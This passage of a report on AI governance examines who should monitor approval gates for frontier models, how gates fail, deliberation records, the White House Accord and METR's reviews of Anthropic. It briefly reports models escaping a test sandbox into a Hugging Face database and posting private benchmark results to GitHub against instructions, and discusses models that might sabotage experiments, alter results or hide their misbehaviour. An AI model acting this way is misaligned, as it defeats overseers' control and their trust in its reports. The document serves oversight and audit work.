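# Who should monitor AI model approval gates, and when a gate should be declared failed

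## What an approval gate is and how it can fail

An approval gate is a point at which named people, called approvers, must say yes before an AI model moves to its next stage. The three most important moves are from training into use by the company's own staff, from staff use to public release, and into work on the model's successor. Approvers base their decisions on test results that other staff give them and on the company's safety framework, the published rules that set out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires and who decides.

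A gate is useful only if it would stop a model that should be stopped. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it would, because careful and careless approvals both end in a launch. A gate therefore needs a watcher, meaning a person or body that checks the quality of approvals without making them. The questions of who should be the watcher and when it should declare a gate failed became practical in September 2026, when six large AI companies promised the White House that they would open their safety controls to outside audit.

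### From training to the next model

A hypothetical model, M, is trained in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's own sandboxes, which have virtual machines around each workload, a perimeter around the whole cluster and no live internet access. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances.

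M's first gate therefore stands between research and internal use. This gate matters even though no customer is involved yet. Once M is in internal use, employees can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to a summary of the same post in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, both with models that the public could not use. In one, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In the other, a model instructed to keep its benchmark results private got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

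At the release gate, the approvers must instead judge whether M's safeguards will hold against very large numbers of strangers, some of whom want to misuse M.

The last step, work on M's successor, is the least clearly marked. OpenAI's three stages do not include it. M begins to help with the next model as soon as research staff use it for their daily work, so a company that wants a separate decision at that point has to create one. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), comes closest with two thresholds for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. At High, OpenAI specifically requires stronger security controls, but no extra approval before the model helps to build another. A model reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research.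 OpenAI then commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

That gap matters more than it did a year ago. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but at 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

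Infobae reports two other findings relevant to the successor gate. Researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, whereas for the previous model they had credited every central idea to people. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. A preference is a weak measurement, but the poll question is very close to the wording of the High threshold.

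People still decide whether OpenAI develops or deploys a system, as the company stressed in September when it announced that it had an "automated research intern" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026), but they increasingly base those decisions on work done by models. Transformer raises the possibility that a capable model could sabotage experimental code, alter numbers or hide inconvenient results. If a model writes the tests for its successor, wrongly approving it can make the evidence used to approve the successor unreliable.

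### OpenAI's approval chain

An appendix to OpenAI's 2025 framework sets out who decides. Staff first run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. If the model may have crossed a threshold, they add a Safeguards Report on how the company will contain the risk. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

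The advisory group recommends, leadership decides and a board committee oversees. Strictly speaking, the approver is one person. Leadership also appoints the group's chair, who makes its final decisions, and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership may act without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. However, the group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and a model outside the framework never reaches the gate.

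OpenAI has changed its documents several times since. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework refers to the 2025 appendix for deployment decisions, and OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the older framework "remains the foundation". The new framework adds a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Someone monitoring the gate can use these conditions because they commit the approvers in advance to what would change their minds.

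In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was by then preparing another version of the framework and considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. The roles in the 2025 appendix therefore predate that rewrite.

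The November post is broader in scope than they are, but looser about the advisory group's role. OpenAI now requires a safety review at each stage and has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The 2025 text covered agents in purely internal use only when they were significant and substantially advanced the frontier of capability, or when OpenAI forecast a severe risk during development. However, the 2025 text required the advisory group to review every deployment in scope, whereas the November post says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This may just be casual phrasing in a blog post, but a watcher would need to know whether the group's review is still compulsory before saying that OpenAI had skipped a required step.

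### Testing the model and checking the approvers

People often use the word "oversight" for two different jobs without distinguishing them. One is testing the model to find out what it can do, whether it behaves as its makers intend and whether its safeguards work. The other is checking whether the approvers saw those results, understood them, applied the company's criteria and could have refused approval.

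Good evaluations don't make up for a poor approval process. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has four embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as its staff, whose assignments include assessing whether a model could work covertly against its developers. Even if they do this superbly, their reports could reach the advisory group only an hour before the vote, or arrive in good time and have no effect on the decision.

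Whoever monitors a gate needs evidence about the approval decision itself, because a model's later behaviour doesn't settle whether the decision was sound. A harmless model can pass a gate that would also have let a dangerous one through, and a model can cause harm even after a careful decision based on the best evidence available at the time.

### Three kinds of gate failure

A gate has failed when it no longer reliably stops models that its own criteria should stop. This happens in three ways, and each calls for a different check.

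The simplest failure is a bypass, in which someone moves a model past the gate without the required decision. For example, an engineering team might retrain an approved model on new data, record it as a minor update and connect it to the company's code without submitting it to the approvers. The team might not think of this as breaking a rule. Such updates can be hard to classify in practice. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, when staff fine-tune a model that is below the High threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly, and someone has to notice that reason. If OpenAI's chief executive approved a model without consulting the advisory group, however, that would not be a bypass, because the 2025 rules allow it.

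Approvers can also approve a model that fails their own criteria. Suppose a company's rules forbid release if hired testers can extract instructions for a weapon within ten hours. The testers need only six, but with a competitor about to launch, the committee approves the model on a promise to fix the weakness next month. Anyone with the test report can see this breach because the rule is so definite. Real criteria leave more room for judgment. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through a holistic judgment of all the evidence. It may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. There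 may be good reasons for such flexibility, but it means that a monitor can rarely prove a breach from the outcome and has to examine the approvers' reasons.

The hardest failure to see is an empty approval, in which the approvers go through the steps but could not have recognised a bad model or could not have refused it. In a hypothetical case, a committee of five receives a 300-page safety case at noon and must vote at five o'clock. The risk is in cybersecurity, which none of them knows. The company has already announced the launch date, and no member has ever voted no. They read the summary, ask two questions, write down their reasons and approve the model, so the paperwork is in perfect order.

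OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access. Approvers who relied on those evaluations could not have recognised the problem, however conscientious they were. The episode falls well short of showing a failed gate, because the fault lay in the tests and observation during limited use found the problem. Repeated failures of this kind would be stronger evidence that the gate had failed.

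A watcher can find a bypass by comparing the models actually running with the list of approvals, and can find an approval that went against the criteria by comparing the evidence with those criteria. Neither check exposes an empty approval, because its paperwork looks like that of a sound one. To find empty approvals, a watcher has to test the approvers, for instance by giving the committee a planted test case, a submission its makers know to be unacceptable, and seeing whether the committee objects.

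### Five kinds of watcher

Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's controls work and are independent of the people who run them. Board committees are groups of directors who oversee management. OpenAI's committee has twice formally asked for models to be delayed, according to its chair's court testimony, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that follows the company's restructuring. Independent auditors are outside organisations that examine a company's controls and give assurance, an evidence-backed statement that a control works. Government bodies include safety institutes, which mainly test models, and regulators, which can have legal powers to demand documents and impose penalties. Employees can use whistleblower channels to report what they saw at a gate, sometimes before any auditor knows to look.

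### The White House Accord

Three of these five appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
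2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

The four layers give neither government nor whistleblowers a monitoring role. According to the National Law Review, the accord designates no agency to supervise compliance and carries no penalties; Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of national-security agreements on foreign investment objects to the accord's central sentence, in which the signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. No one can show that a company has broken a belief. The criticism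 is fair, although the accord also contains a firmer line, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. In it, the companies declare themselves committed to the controls and audits whether or not any law requires them, which is a promise, but one that nobody can enforce.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force met the six companies and the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. SpaceX was now listed in place of xAI.

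| What each company is to do | By |
| --- | --- |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Create an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

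The last item is less firm than the rest. According to the White House wording in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet.

Under the accord, auditors must assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection" operate as intended, but none of the four layers mentions the decision to approve a model. An auditor could therefore satisfy the text by testing every sandbox and alarm without ever asking how the approvers reached a decision. The National Law Review lists further omissions: who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, which methods to use, what to report and whether to publish it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

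Stan notes that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company meets the December deadline by hiring an auditor, so its board committee could review compliance in January before the auditor has reported anything.

The accord also does not define when a gate has failed. Companies are to fix the "issues" that their teams and auditors identify, but no result would require anyone to declare a gate failed, and the signers did not settle what a board committee must do with a serious finding. If an auditor learned that approvers had passed a plainly unacceptable model planted as a test, the company could log this as one more issue to fix and keep using the same gate for its next release.

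## Recording the deliberation and opening it to inspection

A watcher usually reviews an approval after the vote. By then the approvers know how the launch went, some may have changed jobs, and the company may have rewritten its safety framework. To judge the approval fairly, the watcher needs a deliberation record, meaning the evidence, drafts, objections, votes and reasons behind the decision, saved by staff at the time.

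### What the record must hold

A record is good enough if a competent stranger can use it to work out what the approvers knew, which rules they applied and why they approved the model, but ordinary meeting minutes rarely meet this standard.

An outside reader first needs a saved copy of the criteria in force on the day of the vote. A link is not enough because companies often revise these documents, as OpenAI has.

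The record should also show when each piece of evidence arrived. Otherwise, a watcher may credit approvers with good judgment when they were only lucky. In March 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 helping to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR could fairly use that fact in March, but nobody deciding before the release could have known it.

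Drafts of the risk assessment show whether a rating changed and what changed it. A drop from "moderate" to "low" is no cause for concern if it happened because a new filter passed its tests, but if it happened on the day the company set its launch date, the watcher should ask why.

The record should show each objection with the response it received, and each condition of approval with an owner and a deadline. Approvers should each write down their vote and reasons before seeing anyone else's, so that each vote reflects an independent judgment. Where an advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides, as at OpenAI, the record should include the recommendation, the decision and the reasons for any difference between them.

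Time spent on a file is a crude measure of how carefully reviewers read it, but someone who opens a 300-page file for twenty minutes hasn't read it. If reviewers relied on a summary by an AI model, the record should include the summary, the model's name and the instructions it was given. A summary by the model under review deserves the least trust, since a model that misbehaves could also leave out the results that show its misbehavior.

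The two invented records below describe the release of model M under the rule from the earlier example, which forbids release if hired testers can extract weapon instructions within ten hours.

| Item | Record that passes inspection | Record that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | Framework version 3.2, copy attached, ten-hour rule marked | "Current framework", with a link to a page that has since changed |
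| Evidence | In-house testers needed 14 hours (report arrived 2 March, 10:15); outside testers needed 12 (5 March, 16:40) | "Test results reviewed" |
| Drafts | Three. Risk fell from "moderate" to "low" in the third, after engineers added a filter; author named | Final version only |
| Objections | Member C: in-house testers knew too little about the weapon. Answer: company hired outside specialists. Member C: still too close to ten hours | "The team resolved all concerns" |
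| Conditions | Repeat the test within 14 days; suspend access if the result is under ten hours; head of safeguards responsible | "Ongoing monitoring" |
| Votes | Four yes, one no (Member C), each with separate reasons | "Unanimous", with one shared paragraph |
| Time | Members had the full file for 26 hours and spent three to seven hours reading | Date of the meeting |
| AI summaries | Two members used one. It omitted the outside test; the secretary corrected it before the vote | No entry, although three members used one |

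Both approvals may have been right. With the complete record, an outsider can check that 12 hours satisfies the rule, and may still conclude that Member C had the better argument. The thin record contains nothing that anyone could check or dispute, and it would read the same if the testers had needed six hours.

### Protecting the record from later editing

The people who keep a record often have the most reason to alter it. The basic protection is a rule that staff may add to the file but never overwrite it, so a correction appears as a new, dated entry beside the mistake.

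Cryptography can make breaches of this rule visible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. A record keeper can chain the entries together:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the newest entry, hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before it, and H is the hash function. Anyone who later alters an entry changes its fingerprint and all those that follow. The company could still recompute the fingerprints from the altered entry onwards, so it should send the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor at the moment of the vote. The auditor can't learn the file's contents from the fingerprint, but can later use it to check within seconds whether the file has changed.

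Hashing can't recover an objection that nobody wrote down, or reveal that approvers settled the matter in a private chat and wrote their reasons afterward. It also gives little protection if a model can write false entries before anyone hashes the record. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and urged companies to treat the tools for observing these systems as security-critical infrastructure. Approval records deserve the same treatment, because Model M may already have access to much of the company's infrastructure when the release vote comes. It should have no means of writing to its own file.

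### Who may see which information

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort what an auditor might ask for into four classes taken from earlier work on outside compliance reviews. They had internal auditors in mind, but the classes apply equally well to other monitors.

| Class | Examples | Sensitivity | What a watcher can't judge without it |
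| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | Safety framework, organisation charts, board minutes | Low | Who had authority to decide |
| Procedural | Test methods, internal procedures, system documentation | Moderate | Whether the company designed its controls well |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records, staff messages | Medium to high | Whether people follow the procedures |
| Technical | Evaluation results, logs, code, model weights | Highest | Whether the approvers' information was accurate |

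Someone who monitors approvals can do most of the monitoring without the most dangerous material. Gomez and colleagues treat release gates as a governance matter and consider technical information less critical for governance audits. The monitor needs the test results that approvers saw and the logs of when they opened them. The monitor doesn't need the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it elsewhere.

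Operational information is much harder to do without, because an auditor who has only documents can confirm that a company has a sensible procedure but not that anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

Gomez and colleagues name three arrangements for sensitive material. Tiered access gives each auditor only the level of material the task requires. In a clean room, auditors read files on controlled machines and can't take copies away. Time-limited access ends on an agreed date, and the company may also cap how much an auditor can look up. OpenAI used limits of this last kind when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, inspect the internal reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini.

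Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR has six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models animal codenames and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its output. But companies can also use access limits to obstruct a watcher. A two-week clean-room review is of little use if the company delivers the file on the thirteenth day. When a company refuses material that an auditor needs, Gomez and colleagues recommend that the auditor offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects the conclusions.

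Professional standards entitle internal auditors to question any employee, whereas outsiders have only the access the company agrees to. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's assessment that autumn. The watcher of an approval gate should choose whom to interview and include the approvers, the staff who ran the tests and anyone who objected. Managers should not attend these interviews, and the record should list every interview the company refused.

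### What METR has seen at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public account of outsiders reading a company's confidential safety arguments. The risk reports explain why Anthropic considers the risk from its models low. They are more like the evidence approvers read than a record of what approvers did with it.

The series began with a pilot in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR also obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic also published an internal review alongside the report and named the two staff members who wrote the review.

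For the March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the full risk report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also received a draft of a review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR judged the redactions by four criteria, which it had also used for the pilot:

1. Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
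2. Justification: whether METR agrees with the company's public reasons.
3. Balance: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether anything removed bears on METR's own disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. METR would also have added "operational security" to the public-safety label. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without giving the public much more information about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The missing text had little influence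 on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's answers changed METR's assessment in several places. METR at first saw a significant issue in the lack of information about whether Anthropic's training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. It downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic shared more results from its automated scan of those tasks and from human checks. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic said that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task without attracting attention, had methodological faults and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. Such answers belong in the deliberation record, because a later watcher won't find them in the published risk report.

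METR's list of what it received for this review includes no minutes, votes or reasons from whoever approved Opus 4.6. The review therefore tests Anthropic's safety argument but provides little evidence about the quality of the approval.

The reports also changed while METR was reviewing them. METR assessed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, one dated 11 February and one received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). It did the same in May for a section on the risk that models might automate research (METR, 2026). For this review, METR used additional nonpublic material from Anthropic and some that it had received for an earlier review. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

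METR published two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, dated August 2026. The first, on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

The second, on 5 November, returned to automated research, and METR compared the public text with a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two, while its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed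 this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out that doubt. An approver deciding whether a model may work on its successor would want to know about the doubt, and unless the record includes the version the approver read, a watcher can't find out whether the approver knew.

That day METR also published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic could redact nonpublic information without METR's agreement, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.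 METR responded with a table of what it had seen but could not describe. It said the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

These redactions do badly on the materiality criterion, whatever the reasons for them. In March, METR hardly needed the missing text to reach its conclusions, but in November the missing evidence was central to them. Readers can tell the difference only because METR disclosed how much the redactions mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, does this in one sentence, stating that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where otherwise noted. Every outside review of an approval gate should include a similar statement.

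### Whether inspection makes approvers less frank

The main objection to recording deliberations and opening them to inspection is that people speak less freely when they know others will read what they say. An approver with a half-formed worry may keep quiet rather than look foolish on the record, and the committee may settle the real question in an unrecorded conversation.

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. Staff had long taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, but most members believed that nobody kept a full record. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, members learned that typed transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a delay of about five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

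Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to check whether each member voiced disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. They looked at speech because members who argued against a proposal often voted for it anyway. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement. That is worrying for an approval gate, where an objection may be the only sign that something is wrong. However, a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of a change from that of other developments, such as Greenspan's growing authority.

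Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) tackled this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They used software to identify the topics in each member's remarks, and compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members have more to gain or lose from being read, because outsiders know less about their ability. In simplified form, the estimate is:

effect = (change among newer members after 1993) − (change among experienced members after 1993)

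Anything that affected all members equally, such as a calmer economy, drops out of the subtraction.

The study found that newer members came better prepared to discuss the state of the economy and referred to data more often. When the committee debated what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and stayed closer to the chairman's line. To weigh these effects against each other, the researchers measured how much later speakers took up topics a member had raised. Newer members gained influence after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

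For an approval gate, this overall result is only partly reassuring. Conformity appeared at the point of decision, when it matters most that someone is willing to say no. Better preparation doesn't make up for that if the only member who has spotted the danger keeps quiet.

The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that the usual remedy, delayed release, is weak. Both studies found less open disagreement even though publication was years away. A five-year delay would also be useless for AI, since a company may have built several more generations of models by then.

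It looks more promising to let the watcher read the whole record, names included, but publish only findings about the gate. The Federal Reserve studies can't show how well this works, because they measured the effect of publication. The arrangement also needs protection against readers inside the company. Members of OpenAI's advisory group owe their seats to leadership and may worry more about the chief executive than about an auditor, so interview notes should go to the watcher and not to management. If approvers file their votes and reasons before they meet, they can argue freely afterwards without a transcript, because the record only needs to add the objections, the answers and any changed votes.

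### Legal privilege and trade secrets

Approvers may also worry about lawsuits, because a note such as "I think this is too risky" could become evidence against the company if a model causes harm. One tempting response is to send the whole discussion through the company's lawyers and claim attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice.

In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. A test result doesn't become secret because someone copied a lawyer into the email. Companies can keep real legal advice in a separate file and give the watcher a list showing the date, author and general subject of each item. If a company claims privilege over the approvers' votes and reasons, the watcher can't assess the approval and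 should report that.

A company that shares privileged material with an outsider can waive the privilege, and an opponent in court may then demand the same documents. US law removes this risk when banks give material to their supervisors, but it doesn't protect material given to private AI auditors. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement on employee-level access for METR therefore lets the company redact privileged information, along with customer data and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

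Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding material from the public than for refusing a watcher. The law protects them as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, and a company can share them under a confidentiality agreement without losing that protection. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

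The argument is reasonable for research methods, and METR accepted similar grounds in March. But Anthropic alone decided how far to apply it. A second outside reviewer, bound by the same confidentiality, could read the removed evidence and say whether it supports the published conclusion, without revealing it to competitors. Most of a deliberation record needs no such arrangement, because the date a report arrived, the wording of an objection and the hours approvers spent reading would rarely help anyone build a better model.

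## Internal audit and board committees

Internal auditors and directors have the easiest access to a deliberation record because they are already inside the company. Auditors can read it the day after the vote without negotiating for access, and directors can order executives to act on what the auditors find. Neither group is much use at an approval gate without the other. Auditors can't stop a release themselves, so they depend on directors, who can. Most directors work part-time, and without auditors they would hear about the gate only from the managers who run it.

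### A separate line to the board

In corporate governance, internal audit is a permanent team that examines whether the company's controls, risk management and governance work. It reports to the board instead of to the executives whose work it examines, and its head is called the chief audit executive. People often use "internal audit" more loosely to mean any check that a company makes on itself.

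Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies need internal auditors because directors depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. For example, a chief risk officer might report that a model's risk is low. The chief audit executive's job is to tell the board how far it can trust that report, and might include pointing out that the testers gave up after two attempts.

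Many listed companies divide risk management into three lines. The first line is the staff who build and run the model, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line advises and challenges them, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. The third line is internal audit, which can judge decisions because it takes no part in them. An auditor who helped design the gate lacks that independence, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before technical or safety staff audit controls they recently worked on.

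The chief audit executive draws up an audit plan, usually for the next twelve months, listing what the team will examine, when, and for how many days. The board approves the plan, which protects the auditors because an executive who wants to keep them away from the release gate has to persuade the directors to remove it. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. AI companies need the quarterly review because their risks can change within months. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people were still directing its model closely, and by November it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI.

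### The case for auditors on the staff

Internal auditors have more time and access than any outsider. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, whereas internal auditors are there all year. They can attend the approvers' meetings, interview the people who ran the tests, and check in June whether a manager has made the fix promised in March.

Regular observation by an internal auditor matters most when a company's own rules would require it to pause. Schuett points out that a pause is extremely expensive, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude the safeguards are adequate, and may comply with the safety framework only on the surface. An auditor who has watched several releases can notice when the committee's questions get easier as the launch date approaches, which someone who visits once a year can't do.

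Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because careful companies are more willing to pay for auditors. No comparable study exists for AI companies, since Schuett found no AI company that appeared to have an internal audit function.

### What to audit, who does it and how often

Gomez and colleagues sort possible audits into three levels and estimate how quickly the findings go out of date.

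| Level | What auditors would ask about M | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Do the tests show what M can really do? | Quickly, as people find new ways around safeguards | High |
| System | Would staff notice misuse or an escape, and could they contain it? | At a moderate pace | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people decide, with the right information? | Slowly | Low |

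An approval gate is part of governance, but an audit that looks only at governance can miss serious problems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax kept written risk registers and incident policies but left a known software vulnerability unpatched. Auditors of a gate therefore also need to check a few of the test results that the approvers relied on.

Governance findings about AI seem likely to go out of date sooner than Gomez and colleagues expect. They expect such findings to last because companies seldom change who decides what, but OpenAI changes its framework documents so often that an early 2026 audit of its gate would already need checking against the new rules.

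A company can staff internal audit entirely with employees, hire an outside firm for the whole job, or employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, which is called co-sourcing. Employees know the company and can work within its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs to be given more sensitive material, knows less about how staff work in practice, and may hope to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing. This seems right for a release gate, because the chief audit executive can keep the most sensitive files in-house and still hire, for example, a biologist to judge whether the approvers understood a weapons test.

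A company can also change who does its internal audit as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced the work in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and by 2024 did most of it itself.

Timing is harder because companies typically audit their highest-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, three more models would pass through the gate before the next audit. Quarterly audits would keep up, but they would take safety staff away from their work for interviews and document requests. The alternatives are a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance, and continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time.

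Software can check for bypasses of the gate every night, but people need to judge whether approvers understood a safety case. They could do this once a year and after any serious incident.

### One audit of a release gate

Gomez and colleagues list "deployment decision governance" as something internal auditors could examine. The three audits in their illustrative plan instead cover cyber tests, safety filters and incident response, with 80 to 100 days for each. The following invented example applies their proposed control tests to the gate at the company that built M.

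The auditors first need a complete list of what should have gone through the gate. They take it from the deployment system, because the approvers' register would omit any model that bypassed them. The system lists 42 model versions deployed over the year. The register lists 40 approvals, four for major releases and 36 for smaller updates. One of the two missing versions is a retrained copy of M that an engineering team had recorded as a minor fix.

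The auditors then choose files to read in full. They take all four major releases and a random eight of the 36 updates. A sample this small can easily miss a problem. If three of the 36 updates have the same defect, the chance that none of them is among the eight is:

(28/36) × (27/35) × (26/34) ≈ 0.46

Reading 16 updates instead would cut the chance to about 0.16. The auditors should therefore run all automatable tests on every version, and sample only for work that requires reading and interviews.

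For each of the twelve files, they apply four tests:

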